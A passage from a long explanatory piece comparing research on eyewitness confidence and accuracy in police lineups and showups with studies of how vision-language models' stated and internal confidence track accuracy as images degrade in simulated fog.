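The Houston estimates still depend on the lineups having been fair. Wells himself, with Nancy Steblay, warned in 2020 that innocent suspects in Houston may have fitted the witness's description better than the fillers did. One check had found no such problem. Given only the description, people who had not seen the crime picked the suspect 18% of the time in 30 randomly chosen lineups, close to the 17% expected by chance. In 2025 Wixted and Mickes also refitted the model to allow for innocent suspects being more familiar than fillers, and the estimates didn't change.

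The model in that second check counts a suspect as guilty if he matches the witness's memory much better than the fillers do. It could therefore have counted a few innocent men as guilty if they were very familiar to the witnesses, for example from photographs online. The 97% is a reasonable estimate for well-run lineups, but it is not a direct measurement.

A smaller field study from Hennepin County, Minnesota, supports the same conclusion. Witnesses there made 26 rapid and absolutely certain identifications from lineups of strangers, and 25 were of the suspect. If they had chosen at random, they would have picked the suspect about four times.

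### Lookalikes and unfair lineups

The first premise fails if an innocent suspect looks a lot like the culprit. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault committed by a serial rapist who strongly resembled him. The police suspected McAlister because he looked like a composite sketch made with the victim's help. Wixted and Wells point out that such a resemblance is to be expected, because a search based on a good likeness tends to find people who look like the culprit. Searches based on security camera images carry the same risk.

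The signal-detection model illustrates how accuracy falls when innocent suspects resemble the culprit. Suppose signals average 0 for innocent suspects and 2 for guilty ones, measured in standard deviations, and a witness is certain when the signal exceeds 2. Then 50% of guilty suspects and 2.3% of innocent ones pass the threshold, and with equal numbers of each, witnesses who are certain are right 96% of the time. If the innocent suspects resemble the culprit enough to average 1, 16% of them pass the same threshold, and accuracy falls to 76%.

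Experiments have found drops of about this size. In Wetmore and colleagues' experiment, suspects chosen at the highest confidence were guilty 100% of the time when the lineups were fair and 80% when the innocent suspect stood out. Colloff and colleagues gave the culprit a distinctive feature such as a black eye. High-confidence accuracy was about 66% when only the suspect in the lineup had the feature, and about 86% when every face had it or none showed it. Wixted and Wells could not explain why even the fair lineups in that experiment fell short of the usual 95% or more.

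The proposed remedy is to choose fillers based on whatever led the police to the suspect. If a sketch or a camera image produced the suspect, the fillers should resemble that image as closely as he does. An innocent suspect will still look like the culprit, but so will everyone else in the lineup. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because the police may not know how close the resemblance is.

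### Showups, where there are no fillers

Police often use a showup instead of a lineup. Officers stop someone soon after a crime and bring the witness to look at that person alone. More than 60% of American police agencies use showups. They lack the protection that fillers provide, and in most laboratory studies with photographs, confidence has predicted accuracy less well in showups than in lineups.

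Mickes, Amendola and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting accuracy in eyewitness showups*, tested showups with live people. At a science festival in Bristol, 229 visitors looked at an actor for ten seconds from twelve feet away. About five minutes later, they saw either the same actor in different clothes or another actor of the same sex and race. All 72 participants who said the second person was definitely the same were right. Of those who said "probably" or were guessing, 81% were right. Of those who said the person was definitely someone else, 92% were right.

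The task was fairly easy. The participants knew to memorize a face and had to remember it for only a few minutes. The innocent "suspect" was another actor, whereas police stop people because they fit a description.

The same researchers then examined 153 showups from police records in Denver and Hartford. They could not know who was guilty, so they had two retired prosecutors rate the strength of the other evidence in each case from 1 to 5. They treated ratings of 4 or more as a sign of guilt and ratings of 2 or less as a sign of innocence, and left out 11 cases that fell in between.

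| Witness's statement | Strong evidence | Weak evidence | Share with strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely the person | 72 | 7 | 91% |
| Probably the person | 35 | 1 | 97% |
| Possibly the person | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Not the person | 4 | 13 | 24% |

Hesitant identifications differed clearly from the rest, but "definitely" was no better than "probably," possibly because people use such words differently. The prosecutors' ratings are also an imperfect substitute for knowing who was guilty. They were based on files that included police reports and case outcomes, and a confident identification may have influenced both. If it led detectives to search harder for evidence, confidence would appear to predict guilt even if it did not.

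The results also depend on how officers run the showup. In a 2022 field experiment by Eisen and colleagues, the suspect stood beside a police officer with his hands held as if handcuffed. Half of the false identifications came with high confidence, compared with 27% in laboratory showups. Mickes and colleagues think this suggestive staging explains why Eisen's results were worse than their own.

### Witnesses whose confidence is a poor guide

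The second premise holds on average, but some witnesses are exceptions. *Convicting with confidence?* (Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues, 2020) makes the strongest criticism, citing research in which witnesses who were weak at recognizing faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident. Young children also tend to be overconfident in their mistakes, and some studies find that confidence becomes less informative from about age 40.

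Wixted and Wells exclude children from their claim, but a court usually has no test of how well an adult witness recognizes faces. An average accuracy of 97% can include a minority of witnesses who are far less accurate, and a court cannot identify them by how confident they sound.

The fillers can also undermine the second premise. In some experiments, adding faces that looked nothing like the culprit made witnesses more confident when they wrongly chose an innocent person who resembled him. Their confidence partly reflected how much more that person looked like the culprit than the other faces did. This is another reason to insist on fair fillers.

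Berkowitz and colleagues object most to the idea that initial confidence outweighs everything else in a case. They quote Wixted testifying at a 2019 New York trial that confidence on the first test was the most important factor. Wixted and Mickes have since rejected the slogan "confidence trumps all." They recommend weighing confidence with other evidence, including how quickly the witness decided and the words she used.

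### Influences before the first test

The third premise is the hardest to verify. Berkowitz and colleagues give the example of a store clerk punched by a customer. The clerk sees a newspaper mugshot of a man arrested for another assault and becomes convinced that this is his attacker. The police then hold a lineup, and he picks the man with high confidence. This counts as a first identification, but the mugshot had already changed the clerk's memory.

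Something similar may be common. Berkowitz and colleagues examined 703 exonerations in a national registry that involved mistaken witnesses. In 321 of them (46%), the innocent person first became a suspect because of a witness's memory. In some of these cases, the witness had seen the person on the street and called the police. A lineup held afterwards partly tests whether the witness recognizes the person from that encounter.

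Police can also influence a witness before the lineup begins. In an experiment by Quinlivan and colleagues, witnesses heard suggestions that the culprit would be in the lineup. The suggestions largely canceled the effect of a later warning that he might be absent, and led witnesses to make more mistaken identifications, with greater confidence. Wixted and Wells acknowledge that nobody has found a workable way to prevent such suggestions.

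The dispute extends to what past wrongful convictions show. Wixted and Wells write that in most cases where DNA later cleared a misidentified person, the witness had at first identified that person with low confidence or not at all. Brandon Garrett, who co-wrote *Convicting with confidence?*, had collected the trial records they rely on. In 91 of 161 cases, the records contain at least one warning sign, such as the witness having first picked a filler, another suspect or nobody, or having admitted at trial to being unsure at the time. The other 70 cases have no reliable record of the witness's initial confidence. The police had recorded the whole identification procedure in only four of the 161.

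The records therefore support the claim that many of these mistakes began with doubt, but they can't show that confident first mistakes are rare. The cases with missing information probably include errors of both kinds. Some witnesses will have forgotten their early doubts, as Thompson did, and others may have been confidently wrong from the start.

### When only some of the conditions are met

Real procedures often meet only some of the five conditions. Wixted and Wells note that no American jurisdiction used blind administration as recently as 2001, but eight states required it by law by 2017. The Association for Psychological Science's summary of the debate, *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, raises the question of what anyone can conclude in the many cases where conditions are not pristine. Loftus and Greenspan, whose commentary it discusses,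 still regarded the synthesis as an important advance.

Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017), in *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message*, replied that pristine conditions are sufficient for confidence to be informative but may not be necessary. They pointed out that accuracy rises with confidence about as steeply in unfair lineups as in fair ones, though it reaches a lower maximum. They feared that juries might ignore a witness's confidence because of a small procedural fault and rely on weaker evidence instead.

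Their evidence for this varies in strength. In one experiment, 93% of the suspects chosen were guilty whether or not participants had heard that the culprit might be absent, but the researchers did not collect confidence ratings in those two groups, so the result concerns only accuracy. In another, administrators who knew which person was the suspect steered witnesses toward him. Witnesses who picked an innocent suspect became less confident, while those who picked the guilty one did not, so confidence still helped separate correct choices from mistaken ones. In an earlier experiment by Garrioch and Brimacombe, however, witnesses who chose the person their administrator expected were much more confident than others, although the culprit was never in the lineup.

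Mickes, Clark and Gronlund argue persuasively that if two witnesses go through the same flawed procedure, the more confident one is usually more likely to be right. But their argument doesn't show that the 97% figure, which comes from fair lineups, also holds for unfair ones. In an unfair lineup, a witness who is certain may be right only 70% or 80% of the time, and a court rarely has the information to work out which figure applies.

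### Why low confidence is always a warning

High confidence can come from a strong memory, an unfair lineup or an encouraging remark, so low confidence is easier to interpret. The faults described above mostly raise confidence, so a witness who is still unsure despite them probably has a weak memory signal. Wixted and Wells conclude that a hesitant first identification indicates a high risk of error regardless of the quality of the procedure. Berkowitz and colleagues, who disagree with them on much else, agree that it may be a warning sign.

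A recipient can therefore treat low confidence as a warning without first investigating the procedure. Thompson's hesitation over the photographs should have worried the police even if the set had contained fillers. Low confidence is also a warning when the witness had plenty of time and light, because one explanation for her doubt is that the suspect is not the man she saw.

A hesitant identification is still evidence of guilt, though weak. In most experiments it is right more often than chance, but its accuracy in practice depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of lineups in which the suspect is guilty.

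### The three premises for a vision-language model

People who rely on a VLM's stated confidence depend on premises similar to those for trusting a witness's confidence, even though a VLM does not remember a crime. Experiments on models can test each premise.

1. **Does the correct answer usually produce a stronger internal signal than a wrong one?** For a model, the nearest equivalent of a memory signal is its internal confidence. That signal should also weaken when the image is blurred, dark or missing the relevant detail.
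2. **Does the model's stated confidence reflect that signal?** People have years of practice at recognizing faces and finding out whether they were right. A model's training may not have linked its confidence statements to its accuracy in the same way. The link was weak in the small model tested on food photographs.
3. **Has anything other than the image changed the confidence before the user records it?** The wording of the question, a hint about the expected answer or an earlier turn in the conversation could all do so. A fresh context removes the earlier turns, but a leading question has its effect on the very first answer.

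## Whether confidence falls when the view gets worse

Jennifer Thompson saw her attacker in a dark room, and no police procedure could have improved her view. The figure of about 97% for confident identifications includes both witnesses who saw the culprit well and witnesses who saw him badly. Psychologists long assumed that the second group would be less reliable even when certain. People who show a VLM a foggy traffic camera image face the same problem. They may unknowingly act on a guess unless the model's confidence falls along with its accuracy as the image gets worse.

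### The likelihood-ratio account

Semmler, Dunn and colleagues (2018), in *The role of estimator variables in eyewitness identification*, proposed that witnesses allow for a bad view. A woman who saw a thief from across a parking lot, for example, would realize that her memory of him is weak and require a stronger sense of recognition before saying she is certain. Contrary to the old assumption, a bad view would then make confident identifications rarer without making them much less accurate.

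The signal-detection model shows how this could work. A bad view moves the memory signals from guilty and innocent suspects closer together. Psychologists call the gap between the two averages *d*′ ("d-prime") and measure it in standard deviations. When *d*′ is 0, the witness can't tell the culprit from anyone else. The likelihood ratio *L* of a signal is how many times more probable that signal is if the suspect is guilty than if he is innocent. If innocent suspects' signals average 0, guilty suspects' signals average *d*′ and both have a standard deviation of 1, a signal of strength *s* has the ratio

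$$L(s)=e^{\,d' s-d'^2/2}\qquad\text{so that}\qquad s=\frac{\ln L}{d'}+\frac{d'}{2}$$

Suppose a witness claims certainty only when *L* is at least 20. After a good view, with a *d*′ of 2, she needs a signal of 2.5. After a poor view, with a *d*′ of 1, she needs 3.5. This table compares her with a witness who makes no allowance for the poor view, assuming equal numbers of guilty and innocent suspects and judging one face at a time:

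| | Good view | Poor view, same threshold | Poor view, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal needed for certainty | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Guilty suspects identified with certainty | 31% | 7% | 0.6% |
| Innocent suspects identified with certainty | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| Accuracy when certain | 98% | 91% | 96% |

The witness who raises her threshold keeps most of her accuracy but is almost never certain. The formula also predicts that the threshold for picking anyone at all should fall. A face equally likely to belong to the guilty person or an innocent one has a signal of *d*′/2, which is 1 after the good view and 0.5 after the poor one. A witness with a poor view should therefore pick someone more readily, even though she should require a stronger signal before claiming to be certain.

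### Identifications from 10 to 210 feet

Wixted and Mickes tested these predictions on the experiment by Ayala, Smith and Wells. Its participants watched the culprit from a simulated distance of 10, 60, 110, 160 or 210 feet. As the distance grew, the threshold for picking someone fell and the threshold for high confidence rose, as predicted.

At 10 feet, 33% of participants identified a suspect with high confidence (more than 400 identifications). At 210 feet, fewer than 3% did (33 people). Accuracy dropped noticeably only at 210 feet, where 89% of the suspects chosen with high confidence were guilty. Most participants with a very distant view apparently realized that they had not seen enough.

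However, the 89% leaves out fillers. At 210 feet, almost half of all high-confidence choices were of fillers, so if every wrong choice counts as an error, only about half of the confident witnesses were right. Choosing a filler wouldn't lead to a prosecution, but these choices show that the few people who were still certain at 210 feet were far too confident in their memories.

The same distinction explains a dispute about the robbery witnesses in Houston. The field study there recorded seven viewing conditions for each case, such as lighting and length of exposure. In 2021 Giacona, Lampinen and Anastasi separated cases with at most one poor condition from cases with two or more. When witnesses made a choice with high confidence, they picked the suspect 87% of the time in the first group and 71% in the second, and otherwise picked fillers. The researchers concluded that a poor view makes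 even confident witnesses less accurate. Wixted and Mickes replied that the experiment by Ayala and colleagues had similar shares, 88% at the two shortest distances and 73% at the next two, but that these corresponded to suspect accuracies of 98% and 96%. Both conclusions are reasonable. The extra filler choices show weaker memory, but in a fair lineup of six only about one mistaken choice in six lands on an innocent suspect.

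### Studies in which high confidence failed

In 2020 Lockamyeir and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 3,762 participants and simulated distances of 3, 10 and 20 meters. Wixted and Mickes estimated its results from the published graphs. At 3 meters, 121 participants identified a suspect with high confidence, and about 97% of those suspects were guilty. At 20 meters, only 19 of 1,194 participants did, and 63% of those suspects were guilty.

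Although 20 meters is only about 66 feet, the participants' memories were far worse than the other experiment would suggest for that distance. Their *d*′ was 0.29, so they could barely tell the culprit from an innocent person. Simulated distances evidently can't be compared across experiments, and the strength of the memory is a better guide than the number of feet. The 63% is also imprecise, because with only 19 identifications, a few inattentive participants could have changed it a lot.

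Other work suggests that the relation between confidence and accuracy holds until the view becomes very poor. Davis and Peterson (2022), in *Simulated viewing distance impairs the confidence–accuracy relationship*, found that it weakened at long distances but not at moderate ones. In 2019, Nyman and colleagues showed people live targets outdoors from 5 to 110 meters away. Confident identifications stayed accurate up to 40 meters, and beyond that hardly anyone was highly confident. Palmer and colleagues varied viewing time instead of distance. People who saw a face for 5 seconds identified it less often than people who saw it for 90, but highly confident people were very accurate in both groups.

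Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025) got much worse results in *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*. They had 1,055 people, including 842 children aged 5 to 13, watch a theft through virtual reality headsets. In the video, two men approached a woman on a park bench and ran off with her bags. The thieves were visible for 6 seconds in one version and 34 in the other. Each participant then viewed two lineups, one for each thief, and rated their confidence on a four-point scale from "very unsure" to "very sure." One lineup included the culprit and the other did not.

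Memory was weak in every group, with *d*′ between 0.14 and 0.66, and longer exposure made no reliable difference. When children were "very sure" of a suspect, he was guilty about 56% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Children aged 9 to 13 reached about 70%, while those aged 5 to 8 were close to chance.

Adults were "very sure" in only 3% of their decisions on lineups with the culprit, compared with about 30% for the youngest children. Across both kinds of lineup, adults made eight "very sure" choices, all of fillers, which is too few to calculate suspect accuracy at this level. At "sure," the next level down, the counts give an accuracy of about 73%. The adults' reluctance to claim the highest confidence fits the likelihood-ratio account, but their accuracy at "sure" is a problem for anyone who would count that answer as high confidence.

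The reason even a 34-second view left such poor memories is unclear. Eye-tracking recordings from a sample of participants showed that the thieves were in view at least 90% of the time on average, so people had not just looked elsewhere. Moore and colleagues suggest that the two culprits may have divided people's attention, that a realistic scene contains more distractions than a flat video, or that the headset's image was not sharp enough. Because no group had a strong memory, the experiment can't show at what point confidence stops being reliable.

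### What the two sides disagree about

Both sides agree that the relation between confidence and accuracy must fail at some point. Moore and colleagues quote Mickes and Wixted's statement that there is "undoubtedly some low level of discriminability" at which it breaks down. One disagreement is over how accurate confident witnesses have to be for the relation to hold. Moore and colleagues take the claim by Wixted and Wells to mean at least 95%, so they count the 89% accuracy at 210 feet as a failure. Wixted and Mickes consider the same figure surprisingly high for such a distant view.

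They also disagree about how much it matters that confident identifications are rare after a bad view. Wixted and Mickes argue that this rarity could explain why researchers studying DNA exonerations have so seldom found a witness who was confident when first making the mistaken identification. They add that a real witness who didn't get a good look can say so and never view a lineup, whereas participants in an experiment have to view one. This is a good reason to expect few confident mistakes overall, but it helps a court less, because the witness it hears from may be one of the few who were confident despite a bad view.

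People may not know enough about their own memory to make the right allowance for a poor view. Moore and colleagues note that laypeople and experts often disagree about how lighting or distance affects witnesses. They also cite an experiment in which answering easy or difficult questions before a lineup changed how strong people believed their memory was, but not their ability to recognize the culprit. Witnesses who adjust their thresholds according to such beliefs will sometimes adjust them wrongly, and in a real case nobody can measure *d*′ for a single witness to find out whether this has happened.

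The results for adults favor the likelihood-ratio account over most of the range of viewing conditions that researchers have tested, including the poor conditions of many Houston robberies. Near the limit of what a person can recognize, the evidence both for and against the account rests on small numbers. The account looks wrong for young children.

### The same experiment with fog and five models

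A person who looks at a photograph taken in thick fog can see the fog as well as the shapes in it. To find out whether models' confidence responds to fog, Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, took 1,000 clear photographs containing vehicles or outdoor objects and added simulated fog. They measured it by visibility, the distance at which a black object keeps only 2% of its contrast. At visibility *V*, an object *z* meters away keeps the fraction

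$$t=e^{-3.912\,z/V}$$

of its contrast. They used eight levels, halving the visibility each time from 250 meters to 1.95. An object 14 meters away, about the typical depth of these scenes, keeps 42% of its contrast at a visibility of 62.5 meters, 3% at 15.6 meters and 0.1% at 7.8 meters. A second series imitated clear ocean water, which absorbs red light more than blue.

Fauzan and Surya tested five open models with 2 to 5 billion parameters. They marked one object in each picture with a red box, which they added after the fog so that it stayed visible. In the identification task, the model chose the object's name from four options, so a guess would be right 25% of the time. In the yes/no task, the model was asked twice whether the object was a particular thing, such as a bus, once with the true name and once with a false one. They recorded the model's internal confidence, measured as the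 probability of its chosen option, and asked it to state its confidence from 0 to 100. In separate prompts, they added an option to decline.

The results for one of them, Qwen3-VL-2B, on the identification task in fog show the general pattern. The last two columns come from the prompts that included an option to decline.

| Visibility | Correct | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Chose "too unclear to decide" | Chose "I don't know" |
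|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph | 99% | 100% | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 99% | 95% | 8% | 1% |
| 31.3 m | 92% | 97% | 94% | 18% | 3% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 91% | 93% | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 53% |
| 3.9 m | 25% | 80% | 90% | 94% | 66% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 81% | 90% | 93% | 64% |

Accuracy fell from nearly perfect to chance, while stated confidence fell by five points.

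Fauzan and Surya summarize the delay between the two as a "blind-spot width":

$$W=\log_{10}\frac{V_{\text{acc}}}{V_{\text{aware}}}$$

Here *V*_acc is the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its level on clear photographs to chance, and *V*_aware is the visibility at which confidence has done the same. If both reach their halfway points at the same visibility, *W* is 0. For Qwen3-VL-2B, accuracy fell to 62%, halfway between 99% and 25%, at 12.4 meters. Internal confidence never fell to its halfway point, so *V*_aware must be below 1.95 meters, the visibility in the thickest fog tested. The width is therefore at least log₁₀(12.4 ÷ 1.95), or 0.80, which means visibility would have to fall to less than a sixth of 12.4 meters before confidence reached its halfway point.

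| Model, at 1.95 m in fog | Correct | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | *W* for internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 25% | 81% | 90% | at least 0.80 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 24% | 68% | 93% | at least 0.86 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 29% | 79% | 100% | at least 0.83 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31% | 84% | 61% | at least 0.79 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 25% | 38% | none usable | 0.07 |

SmolVLM2's internal confidence fell with its accuracy but was too low throughout. On clear photographs, it was 70%, while the model was right 85% of the time. Among the confident models, only Qwen3-VL-4B, the largest Qwen model tested, had a large drop in stated confidence on this task, from 95% to 61%. That was still about twice the model's accuracy. Results in simulated water were similar.

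Internal confidence separated Qwen3-VL-2B's right answers from its wrong ones well in light fog, but barely better than chance in the thickest fog. Its AUROC fell from 0.98 at a visibility of 62.5 meters to 0.89 at 15.6 meters and 0.53 at 1.95 meters. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* had found that internal confidence detected errors almost perfectly, but that result came from images with ordinary photographic faults such as blur and poor light. It may not hold for images that have lost nearly all the relevant detail.

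Ordinary robustness tests can miss this failure. ImageNet-C, a widely used set of artificial image faults, includes five levels of fog. Fauzan and Surya calculated that these correspond to visibilities of roughly 110 down to 55 meters, and all five models stayed within five points of their normal accuracy at those levels.

### Giving the model a way to decline

Fauzan and Surya tried an obvious remedy with two models on 300 of the photographs, adding the instruction "if the image is too unclear to be sure, give a low number." At 1.95 meters, Qwen3-VL-2B's average stated confidence was 96% with the instruction and 90% without it. InternVL3.5-2B's was 90% with it and 94% without. Both models were right about a quarter of the time.

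Adding a fifth option to the identification task, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide," worked much better. At 7.8 meters in fog, the four confident models chose it on 85% to 97% of questions, compared with 1% to 4% on clear photographs. As visibility dropped, they began choosing it more often at about the point where their accuracy fell, or slightly earlier. These rates are for each level of fog, so they don't show that a model declined the particular questions it would have got wrong. The models also declined some questions they could probably have answered correctly. At 31.3 meters, they declined 18% to 26% of questions, even though they still identified about 90% of objects correctly when they had to answer.

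The wording mattered for one of the four models. When the option was "I don't know," Qwen3-VL-2B chose it on 53% of questions at 7.8 meters in fog, but never on more than 30% in water. The other three models used both wordings similarly. SmolVLM2 chose "too unclear" for 96% of the clear photographs, so choosing that option did not indicate how poor its view was.

Neither wording helped the confident models on yes/no questions. They hardly ever declined to answer, and as the fog thickened they answered "no" to almost everything. At 1.95 meters they rejected nearly every name, true or false, so they were right exactly half the time, yet their internal confidence was between 92% and 100%. InternVL3.5-2B's stated confidence did fall, from 94% to 40%. Fauzan and Surya conclude that the answer reflected whether the object looked visible. This ambiguity is dangerous for a user, because a confident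 "no" to "Is the object in the box a person?" may only mean that the fog has hidden the person. With these models, a user is safer asking what the object is and offering an option that mentions the unclear image.

### Witnesses and models compared

A model that gives a high-confidence answer about a murky picture is the closest match to a confident witness at 210 feet. Fauzan and Surya pooled 8,000 identification questions from the four lowest visibilities in fog and water. Qwen3-VL-2B had an internal confidence of at least 90% on 4,112 of them (51%), and 45% of those answers were correct. At 210 feet, only about 5% of participants made a high-confidence choice, even counting those who chose fillers, and about half of those choices were correct.

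After a very poor view, the witnesses and the model were each right about half the time when they were confident, but the model was confident roughly ten times as often. The witnesses' confidence was also more informative, because a random choice from their lineups, about 44% of which lacked the culprit, would have been right about 9% of the time, compared with 25% for the model. The likelihood-ratio account describes the adult witnesses fairly well and these models badly.

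Part of the difference may come from the task. A witness at a lineup can always pick nobody, but the models had to name an object unless the prompt allowed them to decline. When it did, they declined most of the questions they could no longer answer. This suggests that the fog did register somewhere in the models' processing but had little effect on their confidence in forced answers.

Nobody showed the same foggy photographs to people, so we don't know how quickly human confidence would have fallen. The fog was also simpler than real fog. It was uniform, and it depended on distances that another model had estimated from each photograph. An error in the overall scale of those distances would change every visibility in meters but not *W*, which is a ratio. A more serious limit is that the models are far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Each picture was also shrunk to at most 448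 pixels a side, and two of the models saw only the first 600 or 400 photographs.

### Current commercial models

Kim and Moon (2026) provide the closest evidence on current commercial systems in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* They tested 27 open models and 6 proprietary ones, including GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They showed each model three sample questions with images degraded to a given level by blur, noise, heavy compression, gray blocks or lower resolution. The model then predicted how many of 100 such questions it would answer correctly. This measures whether a model can predict the effect of a bad image, not how confident it is in a particular answer.

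Under blur, 24 of 25 open models predicted a clear fall in their accuracy, and 23 predicted too large a fall. They often predicted zero accuracy, although guessing on multiple-choice questions still produces some right answers. In fog, by contrast, confidence in individual answers barely changed. The two experiments used different questions and mostly different models, but they suggest that a model may respond more sensibly to a question about the image than to one about its own answer.

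The best commercial models forecast better than the open models. Kim and Moon compared each model's forecast with the average drop they had measured across the open models. On blur, noise, compression and gray blocks, the forecasts of GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were only 2 and 3 percentage points less accurate than this average, while the open models' forecasts were 15 points less accurate on average. On lower resolution, the two commercial models' forecasts were slightly more accurate than the measured average, but they still missed the true drop by about 13 and 11 points. Kim and Moon ran the commercial models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so they might forecast better with more reasoning.

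An organization can test its own model by repeating the fog experiment on a small scale. It needs a set of clear images with known answers, several increasingly degraded copies of each, and a fresh context for every question. Plotting accuracy and stated confidence at each level shows whether they fall together. The organization should keep degrading the images until accuracy reaches chance, because in Fauzan and Surya's test a model that looked well calibrated at 62.5 meters was badly overconfident at 7.8 meters.

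## What a model's stated confidence is based on

In the thickest fog that Fauzan and Surya simulated, three small models stated at least 90% confidence but named the object correctly about a quarter of the time. Their confidence must have come from something other than a clear view of the object. Stated confidence has two main possible sources. A model that answers "four mugs" with 90% confidence may be relying on the evidence for that answer, such as how clearly the image shows four mugs and not three. Or it may be relying on the kind of question, because its answers about mugs are usually right. In that case, it would also state 90% confidence if it answered "five mugs".

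*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) separates a model's confidence in its own answer from the difficulty of the question, which is the same whoever answers it. The two are easy to confuse because hard questions lead to more errors. Someone who knew only how difficult each question was could predict a model's accuracy fairly well without reading any of its answers.

### Forecasts and speed in human witnesses

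Before witnesses see a lineup, they have no face to recognize, so they can predict how well they will do only from general beliefs about their memory. *Improving face identification of mask-wearing individuals* (Manley, Chan and Wells, 2022) compared such forecasts with confidence stated after the lineup. In the second experiment, 313 participants each watched four filmed thefts by men whose masks showed only the eyes. Before each six-person lineup, participants estimated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to decide correctly. After the lineup, they rated their confidence in their decision. The accuracy of their suspect identifications rose with the later rating but hardly varied with the forecast.

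Participants could predict which kind of lineup would be easier, but not which of their own decisions would be correct. In half of the lineups the faces wore the thief's mask, and from the second lineup onward participants expected to do better on these. When the culprit was present, they identified him 53% of the time in masked lineups and 38% in unmasked ones.

Cutler and Penrod, in an earlier analysis of nine studies, also found that witnesses' forecasts predicted their accuracy only weakly, and they advised against using forecasts to decide whether to hold a lineup. Manley and colleagues are more cautious about dismissing forecasts, because psychologists once dismissed confidence after a lineup in much the same way.

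A witness's speed is another clue, since a face that matches a strong memory should take less time to pick out. Carlson, Lockamyeir and colleagues (2025) compared speed and confidence as guides to accuracy in *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship*. In their first main experiment, 136 students each studied 36 faces, one at a time, and saw a lineup or a single photograph a minute after each face. The accuracy of suspect identifications ranged from 64% to 96% across levels of confidence, but only from 78% for slow decisions to 91% for fast ones. In a later experiment that varied the sharpness of the studied photograph, accuracy ranged from 69% to 93% across levels of confidence, but only from 76% to 79% across speeds. Speed was most useful in combination with confidence. In the first experiment, fast decisions were more accurate than slow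 ones when the witness was highly confident, but speed made no difference when confidence was low.

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared language models' stated confidence before and after they answered text questions. Confidence stated afterward was better calibrated and predicted correctness better in nearly all settings, but the gains were generally modest. This may be because the later confidence still depends mostly on the question, or because a model could work out much of the answer internally before writing it, whereas a witness can't recognize a face she has not yet been shown.

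### Ways of obtaining a confidence from a model

Researchers began studying stated confidence partly because many commercial services stopped returning token probabilities, according to *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026). These are the main methods:

| Method | Procedure | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Show the model its answer and ask for a number from 0 to 100 | One extra question |
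| Words | Show the model its answer and offer a scale of phrases | One extra question |
| Token probability | Average the probabilities of the answer's tokens | Access to probabilities |
| P(True) | Ask the model whether its answer is true or false, and read the probability of "True" | One extra question and access to probabilities |
| Agreement | Ask the original question several times and count matching answers | Several runs |

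A model can state its confidence in phrases instead of numbers. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offered ten phrases, from "No chance" for 0% to 10% up to "Almost certain" for 90% to 100%, and included the ranges in the prompt. Another measure, P(True), mixes stated and internal confidence. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* obtained it by showing the model its full response and reading the probability of the option that meant "True," so the model never had to write a number.

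To adjust token probabilities for an answer's length, *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses their geometric mean:

$$c=\exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln p_i\right)$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of the answer's *i*-th token and *m* is the number of tokens. Two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 give √0.72, or about 0.85.

No method of estimating a model's confidence is best in every case. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes three earlier comparisons with conflicting results. Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated from repeated sampling, Ni and colleagues found token probabilities better for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found agreement better than stated confidence. The paper also found that which method appears best can depend on how researchers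 measure it, even when the answers are the same.

Every method can fail badly. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 questions about photographs. Its token probabilities averaged 99.9%, but it was right only 55.6% of the time. Agreement fails when a model repeats the same mistake. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 answered each of 48 difficult text questions ten times. On average, 94% of its answers to a question agreed, but the majority answer was right only 58% of the time. The cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave less consistent answers and was right 63% of the time. Combining methods may help. *Elicitation format* cites a comparison in which stated confidence and agreement together beat either alone in 13 of 20 cases.

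### What current models state

In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) had three inexpensive commercial models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, diagnose 318 skin complaints from patients' own photographs. Each model could list up to three diagnoses and rated its confidence in each from 1 to 5. The rating for the first diagnosis averaged 4.1 to 4.2 and barely changed from patient to patient. It correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.18) with the confidence of dermatologists who had seen the same photographs.

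Across all the diagnoses, higher ratings went with better answers. Among diagnoses rated 5, 67% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 47% of GPT-4o-mini's matched a condition listed by at least one of three dermatologists. But models usually put their best guess first and rate it highest, so this pattern could appear even if a model gave every patient's first diagnosis the same rating. The weak correlation with the dermatologists' confidence is not conclusive either, since the cases that are hard for a model may differ from those that are hard for a doctor. The more serious problem is that the ratings vary too little, so a clinic that referred patients to a doctor whenever the model's confidence was low would refer few of them.

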